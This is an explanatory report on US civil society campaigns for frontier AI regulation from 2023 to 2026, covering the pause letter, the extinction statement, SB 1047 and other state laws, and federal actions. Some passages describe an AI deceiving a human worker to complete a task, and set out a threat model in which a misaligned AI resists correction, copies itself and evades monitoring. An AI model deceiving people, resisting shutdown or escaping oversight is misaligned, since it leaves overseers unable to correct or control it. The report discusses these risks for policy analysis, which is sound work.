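# Civil society warnings about unregulated frontier AI in the United States: the groups, the risks they named and the companies' positions, 2023 to 2026

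## What frontier AI is, which groups speak about it, and what "unregulated" means in American law

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, the companies that train them, called frontier developers, are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. Since March 2023, a growing number of American civil society groups (non-profits independent of government and business, from consumer advocates to trade unions) have warned against letting these companies build and release such models without binding rules. The groups differ in what they fear and which rules they want. Many call the industry unregulated, which is true in one important sense but false in several others.

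### Where the frontier begins

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then serve many different applications. Because the definition of frontier models is relative, examples quickly become outdated. The report's examples for March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen months later, federal officials were worrying about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

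A company needs to know whether a law covers it, ideally before it pays for training, so a statute can't easily apply to "whichever models are best right now". Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that went into a model as a stand-in. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's frontier AI law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (an operation is, roughly, one addition or multiplication), counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A good data-centre chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need some 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 25,000 chips running at full speed would need about a month and a half.

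Under the California law, anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer." A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Legislators added this revenue test to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's legislators first tried a test based on computing costs above $100 million, then adopted California's revenue test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. In Congress, a discussion draft of June 2026 included a $50 million revenue minimum in the basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

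Published accounts conflict on how many models exceed the 10^26 threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model comes within several orders of magnitude of it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that a handful already exceed it, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Mondaq's account is much more believable, because Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and a company can be a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

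The more serious problem with computation is that it measures the resources used to make a model rather than the abilities people worry about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. California's threshold counts the computing power used for the first but not the second, so a model can become more capable without getting any closer to the threshold. Legislators seem to have expected the threshold to become outdated before long. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk too, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by January 2027.

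Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency designates a "covered frontier model" with the help of a classified test of its hacking abilities. This approach addresses at least one of the dangers more directly than a numerical threshold would. But outsiders cannot check which models qualify, and a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology could avoid designation.

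### What the law already covers

Congress has passed no statute that sets safety standards for frontier models. President Biden imposed some requirements by executive order, but Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 (Mondaq, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, 2026). The June 2026 order offers developers a voluntary review and includes a clause to prevent it from being read as authority for mandatory licensing. "Unregulated" is therefore accurate in the sense that a company needs no federal permit to release a new model.

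Existing laws apply to AI, so the stronger versions of the claim that it is unregulated don't hold up. One example is the warning by Beller, Branch and colleagues against letting AI "remain lawless", in *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, a statement from the consumer group Public Citizen. Under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, an injured person can sue an AI company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not they involve AI, and states have their own consumer protection statutes. General civil rights and privacy laws also apply, as do criminal laws against breaking into computers. The June order told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing those criminal laws against people who use AI to break in. In October 2026, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White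 House's AI task force, included product liability among the laws he cited for holding developers accountable, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports.

Most of this law, though, applies after harm has occurred. A plaintiff must show an injury and prove that the defendant caused it. That may be enough for a family whose child came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, although even there courts have not settled when software counts as a "product." The law does much less about the harms that AI safety groups have in mind, which nobody has suffered yet or which would be too large for any company to pay for.

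State law fills part of the gap. By 1 July 2026, state legislatures had enacted 109 AI laws that year, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Only California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety practices of frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Injured members of the public cannot sue under any of the three, according to Mondaq's account of the Illinois law. State officials enforce the laws, and victims who want to sue must rely on tort law.

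The federal government can still restrict frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. It cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, which was later explained as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable means of checking its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published in August. The senators accepted that the security concern may have been real, but complained that outsiders could not tell what standard the department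 had applied or when it might do the same again. They asked for a framework in statute.

The American AI industry lacks a published federal standard for frontier models and a body with a legal duty to check them against it. It is not unregulated in the everyday sense, since an official can take a leading product off the market overnight. Public Citizen demands something close to the missing standard and checks: products should have to be proven safe before they reach the public, as with "cars, food, and medicine". But cars and medicines are regulated differently. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, while a carmaker certifies for itself that a car meets federal standards, and the regulator tests and recalls afterwards. Much of the argument among people who all want regulation is over which of these two approaches AI should follow.

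### The tools in dispute

The same few legal instruments come up in nearly every dispute between the groups and the companies, and an example of each makes them easier to tell apart.

The weakest is the *voluntary commitment*, a safety promise that no regulator or court can enforce as such. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed an accord under which companies would set up internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that doesn't. However, a promise can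 gain legal force through a separate law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about whether they do.

Another complaint about voluntary schemes is their secrecy. The government has kept the framework for its voluntary reviews private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

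*Pre-release approval*, at the other end, means that a developer may not release a model until a government body has approved it based on tests. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026, would create this kind of licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. That is a fair description after the events of June, despite the June order's clause on licensing.

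In a *third-party audit*, an independent body with access to a developer's records and systems checks the developer's safety practices. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

*Incident reporting* obliges a company to tell the authorities when something has gone seriously wrong. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under California's definition of an incident, a developer's loss of control over a model is one ground for reporting, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate ground covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only where this materially raises catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that one incident kills or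 seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's network but hurt nobody, that might well fall outside the definition. The definition in the June 2026 federal text does not require actual harm, the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

*Liability* means having to pay for harm. Today a victim generally has to show that the developer was careless or the product defective. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Unlike damages, it can come before the harm, but a plaintiff usually has to convince the judge that the harm is likely and that money would not repair it. In November 2026 four non-profits asked for an injunction that would freeze frontier development.

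*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the June 2026 draft would have set aside, for three years, state rules on how developers build models, but left general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place. Floor preemption, a milder form, sets a federal minimum and displaces only weaker state laws.

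### The groups

The table sorts the main kinds of group by what they chiefly worry about.

| Kind of group | Examples | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America | Companies release untested products and the public bears the cost |
| Civil rights | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, NAACP | Biased automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit |
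| Privacy | Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Center for Democracy & Technology | Surveillance and the harvesting of personal data |
| Child safety | Heat Initiative, Common Sense Media | Chatbots that manipulate children, sexualise them or encourage self-harm |
| Labour | AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA | Lost jobs, and automated monitoring and management of workers |
| AI safety | Future of Life Institute, Encode, Secure AI Project | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control over AI systems |
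| Conservative and faith | Humans First, Institute for Family Studies | Harm to families and human dignity, and the power of large technology companies |
| Environmental | Sierra Club, Food & Water Watch | Electricity and water use, and pollution, from data centres |

The table's rows overlap. Beller and colleagues, writing for Public Citizen, list demands that would fit nearly all of them: protections against biased algorithms in housing and hiring, bargaining rights over automation, safeguards for children, energy oversight of data centres, and human control of autonomous weapons. Coalitions also span rows. The California Legislature (2025) recorded three outside sponsors for SB 53. Two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are AI safety groups, and the third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic policy.

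Civil society groups do not all want more regulation. Two other non-profits, the libertarian Cato Institute and TechFreedom, which works on technology law, argue for lighter rules than most of the groups in the table would accept. Others take positions in between, such as John Bailey in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute. He argues that developers should have to disclose their safety practices because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

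## 2023: calls for a pause, and a dispute over which risks matter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next two months, American groups asked the AI laboratories, a federal agency and Congress for a halt, but they differed on what should be halted.

### Three requests for a pause

The best known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 28 March. The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence. In the letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose one if the companies could not arrange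 it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and the developer would have to meet it. The institute claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but its example was an international principle that AI should pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is much weaker. Its precedents for the pause itself were human cloning, editing the human germline, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics, but none of those fields had several of the world's richest companies competing to sell a product.

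The institute's main objection was that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide for everyone else whether to risk mass propaganda, the loss of most jobs or the loss of control of civilisation. It also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The institute said that point had come.

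The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI textbook author Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and later 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including one for China's president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify new ones, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023). The Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms and soon had a rival company, xAI, so it was reasonable to suspect his motives, though they don't explain why Bengio or Russell signed.

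No leading laboratory announced a pause, and some signatories wanted something different from the pause the letter proposed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told senators in May that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and that a moratorium should focus on deployment (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research non-profit in Washington, filed a 46-page complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission on 30 March 2023. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. The complaint relied on existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It asked the commission to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and ensure that safeguards were in place. CAIDP has kept a public record of the case in *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal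 Trade Commission 2023)* (2023).

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a long list of GPT-4's possible dangers, from disinformation to weapons proliferation. CAIDP argued that OpenAI knew of these dangers and released the model anyway, without an independent assessment. But publishing the list also made it harder to accuse OpenAI of hiding the dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, partly with outside experts. OpenAI itself, however, decided when the results were good enough to release the model.

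In mid-May a CAIDP fellow told the commissioners that the group had not received even an acknowledgement of its complaint. CAIDP filed more evidence on 10 July, citing investigations in Italy, Canada, Japan and elsewhere. Shortly afterwards, newspapers reported that the commission had opened an investigation. CAIDP presents the investigation as a response to its complaint. The commission's questions covered the same issues (bias, privacy, safety and deception), although a consumer regulator might well have asked them anyway. In November the group sent another 37 pages and was still asking for an order.

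*Sorry in Advance!*, an April 2023 report by Claypool and Hunt for the consumer group Public Citizen, starts from harms that journalists and researchers had already documented. It groups them under democracy, consumers, inequality, workers and the environment. The title comes from Snapchat, which had launched a chatbot with a warning that it could be tricked into saying almost anything, and an apology in advance. The cases include ChatGPT's false claim that a law professor had been accused of sexual harassment, and a test in which Google's chatbot Bard produced false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 attempts. The Bard figure shows how easily someone could obtain such text on purpose, but doesn't measure how often ordinary users came across it. The report sets aside "more speculative threats" but still concludes that "we need a pause".

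In early May, according to the news site Common Dreams, Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, asked President Biden to call for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI, and Congress to legislate one, until a regulatory framework existed. In written answers to a working group's questions, Public Citizen conceded that a moratorium, "while justified, is unlikely to be agreed upon".

Each group chose where to intervene based on the harm it feared. Fraud, defamation and fake political videos require a product that people can use, so stopping releases is enough to prevent them, even if companies continue training in private. The Future of Life Institute focused on training because a system might escape its developer's control before any release.

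### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time company leaders signed, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer.

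The extinction warning was easier for a chief executive to sign than the pause letter because it did not call on anyone to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion in its headline that the warning was a marketing ploy. Warning about a product's dangers can make it seem more impressive, but that motive explains the executives' signatures much better than those of the academics, who had nothing to sell.

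The statement gives no reasons. Those that people worried about extinction gave elsewhere fit together roughly like this:

1. *Companies will build AI that outperforms people at most tasks.* Researchers in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* pointed to rapid progress in hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. Many people doubted this premise in 2023. Progress since then has made it much harder to doubt.
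2. *Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.* Marcus told the Senate that developers collect labelled examples of harm and have the system compare new cases with them. A system trained that way may behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones.
3. *A capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to resist correction.* Whatever it is trying to achieve, it will achieve less if someone switches it off, and more if it has money, computing power and people's trust. This requires no malice or consciousness. The best-known evidence in 2023 was a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. That is deception in the service of a task. It is not resistance to the developer.
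4. *Such a system could overpower human attempts to stop it.* The researchers suggest that it might copy itself across servers around the world, influence decision-makers and use weapons, including biological ones. This list shows what an AI might try, and leaves open how well governments, companies and other AI systems would defend themselves.
5. *Competition will keep developers from waiting until they have solved these problems.* Rules bear most directly on this premise, which is why people who accept the argument tend to want them.

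The argument doesn't require certainty. Someone who gives each premise an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a risk of about 3 percent. That is far from a prediction of doom, but it is much more risk than any regulator would accept from a power station. The estimate depends on the guesses used to calculate it, and in 2023 hardly any of those were based on measurements.

*Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, concluded that companies should have to demonstrate safety before they go ahead, as in other high-risk industries. It also cited YouGov polls in which 83% of respondents thought that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. Groups campaigning for tighter rules had commissioned the polls, which measure public worry and provide little evidence about whether the paper's premises are true.

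### "Active harms" and future ones

The sharpest objection to the pause letter came from researchers whose work it had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. ("Stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings together likely words without understanding them.) The Future of Life Institute listed the paper among its evidence that AI poses profound risks. The four replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute.

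They agreed with some of the letter's demands, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed that technology executives should not make these decisions alone. But they objected that the letter left out harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted the people affected to have a say, including the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies and the artists whose work the companies had used. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

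The authors argued in part that lawmakers have limited time, and that spending it on hypothetical minds leaves less for wages or discrimination. But they also objected to how the letter describes AI. They argued that the phrase "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the people who build it to the software itself. They likewise described the race as a choice companies had made for profit, which regulation could change.

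Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thought that executives benefited from the confusion. In the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* (2023), she accused them of using talk of future superhuman systems to "position accountability right out into the future". The institute also signed a joint statement, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, which objected to treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI's risks.

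The authors were right about the letter's emphasis, but they overstated their criticism when they wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and it calls for liability when AI causes harm. Their point about responsibility holds whatever one thinks of the extinction risk, because even when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, a developer chose to release it.

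The safety groups answered that Congress did not have to choose between addressing present and future harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023) endorsed three measures, the first two from AI Now's own policy work. The first was legal liability that developers could not disclaim, which would compensate people harmed by biased systems and make carelessness expensive for anyone building something more dangerous. The second was scrutiny of models from their training data onwards, not only of the products built on them. The third, from the European Union's proposed AI Act, was human power to override automated decisions. This could help people who had been wrongly refused a benefit, and could also help someone notice and disable a hazardous system.

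In October the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth movement with nearly 900 members, to ask for a single licensing system covering everything from discrimination to loss of control. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), they rejected the "false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. They wanted an agency like the one that regulates car safety, although the system they described is much closer to drug approval.

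The reply works well for liability, disclosure and independent testing. It works less well for the measures each side cares about most. One side wants limits on computing power to keep future systems under control, the other wants better pay for content moderators, and neither measure would address the other side's concern. Licensing divided them as well. West feared it would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let licensed companies carry on as before, with no real liability when their systems went wrong. The two camps could support many of the same bills but would still have to decide what to give up in a negotiation.

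### What the companies offered

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. Asked for specific rules, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Before deployment, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and independent experts would check the results. Few industries ask to be licensed, and several senators were clearly pleased with the proposal.

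The details of Altman's licensing proposal were less of a concession. He told Senator Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and not for "what these models are capable of today". GPT-4, the model that CAIDP wanted off the market, would therefore have needed no licence. Altman suggested requiring a licence for models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said a test based on computing power would be easier to apply but less accurate.

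Altman wanted the regulatory burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to spare start-ups and open-source projects. Marcus, who wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, warned that burdensome rules might instead keep small competitors out, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular high-risk uses, such as elections. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, doubted that a new agency would accomplish much without money and scientific expertise, because the companies' scientists would "run circles around" it.

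Congress created no such agency, but the White House negotiated voluntary commitments, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted on 21 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test the security of their models, protect the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it), help develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

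Several of the promises resemble demands in the pause letter, but none required a company to stop anything. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some provided for outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The groups had been making this complaint about the industry for months. In May the privacy group EPIC wrote in *Generating Harm* (2023) that the hurried release of generative AI was clear evidence that "self-regulation has failed". The licence had only been proposed in testimony, so it did not bind OpenAI, and the July commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. By November CAIDP was accusing OpenAI before the Federal Trade Commission of failing to uphold its commitments.

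### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its most important provision for frontier developers used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California later put the same 10^26 figure in its statute.

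These duties were modest, though unlike the July commitments they were binding. A company had to report its test results, but it did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release a model. The duties did not include a pause, or even the licensing Altman had proposed.

Much of the rest of the order dealt with harms that *Stochastic Parrots* and Public Citizen had stressed, and gave federal agencies work to do on discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. CAIDP promptly quoted the administration's promise to "enforce existing consumer protection laws" to the Federal Trade Commission. The order covered both kinds of risk in one document, as the safety groups had said was possible, but mostly through instructions to agencies, which a later president could withdraw.

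President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis, and no federal statute imposed the same requirement. By then, many of the groups that wanted binding rules had turned to state legislatures.

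## State bills on frontier AI safety, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to take care that their models did not cause catastrophes. "I don't have any confidence the federal government is going to act," he told a room of start-up founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The state Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May, the legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws that reuse many of its parts.

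### SB 1047, clause by clause

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that even the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

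The whole bill depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm caused by information from a model did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

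Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's Attorney General the full version on request. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records that would let someone else repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer made that judgement itself and did not need the state's permission, unlike under the licensing system Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

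The bill required the developer to be able to stop training the model and shut down every copy under its control. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power needed a similar ability and had to record who their customers were.

**Audits and reports.** Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the findings. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including a model acting on its own in ways that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

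**Liability.** The Attorney General could have sued for penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, both small compared with a catastrophe costing $500 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which had no such cap, and an injunction before any harm occurred. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed it, and how both compared with those of its competitors.

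### The sponsors and the weapons risk

Three non-profits sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included the service employees' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The coalition was much wider than the one behind the pause letter, but the case for the bill came mostly from the AI safety groups. They stressed the risk that AI could be used to attack power grids and the financial system, or to help develop chemical, nuclear and, above all, biological weapons.

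The concern about biology is that a model could supply expertise. Very few people have the training to make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. A model that explains the science, adapts its advice to the user's situation and helps troubleshoot might let someone with modest training attempt work that used to require a specialist, and might save a specialist time. The user would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the disagreement is about how often those requirements would still stop people once good advice is easy to get.

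In 2024 there was little evidence either way. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, told Newsom that the weapons harms were "theoretical" and that nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties. It called the damage to California's economy "all too real", although that was also a prediction, since the bill had not become law. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) conceded that current systems were mostly incapable of catastrophic harm, but expected that to change soon. In August it said serious misuse might become possible in one to three years.

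That forecast has held up better than NetChoice's dismissal. By mid-2025 Wiener's office was citing "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in the companies' own reports, in a California State Senate press release. The second International AI Safety Report, from early 2026, recorded that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That falls well short of showing that the models would help, and the report also found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still hold people back. In 2026 the risk is serious enough for companies to spend money on it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

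### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, while the Assembly was considering the bill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (SiliconANGLE, *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The employees listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that the companies' own special governance arrangements would not overcome those incentives.

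Their complaint was partly legal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. No law set safety standards for frontier models, so an employee who thought a model dangerous often had nothing illegal to report. OpenAI had also made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars. It dropped this arrangement after Vox reported on it. The website AI for Less Suffering summarises the four commitments the employees wanted from companies: no bans on criticism about risk, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture that allows criticism in public and to regulators, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

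The Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections that same month. The final bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. It did not give comparable protection to employees who went to the press, so it gave less than the signatories had asked for.

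One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented or exposed a breach he said he saw in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. That seems doubtful, because the model would have been far below the bill's computing threshold, and the whistleblower clause would have helped only someone who could reasonably argue that the model might enable mass casualties. His more general point, that companies under pressure can't be trusted to follow their own procedures, is a better argument for the bill. Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote lengthy letters to lawmakers about SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower clause.

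### The objections, tested against the text

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly on the ground that national security is a federal responsibility. In its letter of 21 August, it argued that federal agencies have the expertise on weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but barely discussed what the protocols had to contain. The bill also required developers to consider federal guidance. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, or to work for federal agencies under a contract that strictly conflicted with it. OpenAI wanted a federal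 framework instead, and cited Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order five months later, and Congress still hasn't set safety standards for frontier models.

**Companies would leave.** Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. But the bill's definition of a developer did not require a company to be in California, so moving its head office to Texas might not have exempted it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm, responded that the Constitution does not let California regulate conduct elsewhere, so developers could avoid the bill by leaving. This was a serious constitutional question, but no court had to decide it because the bill was vetoed.

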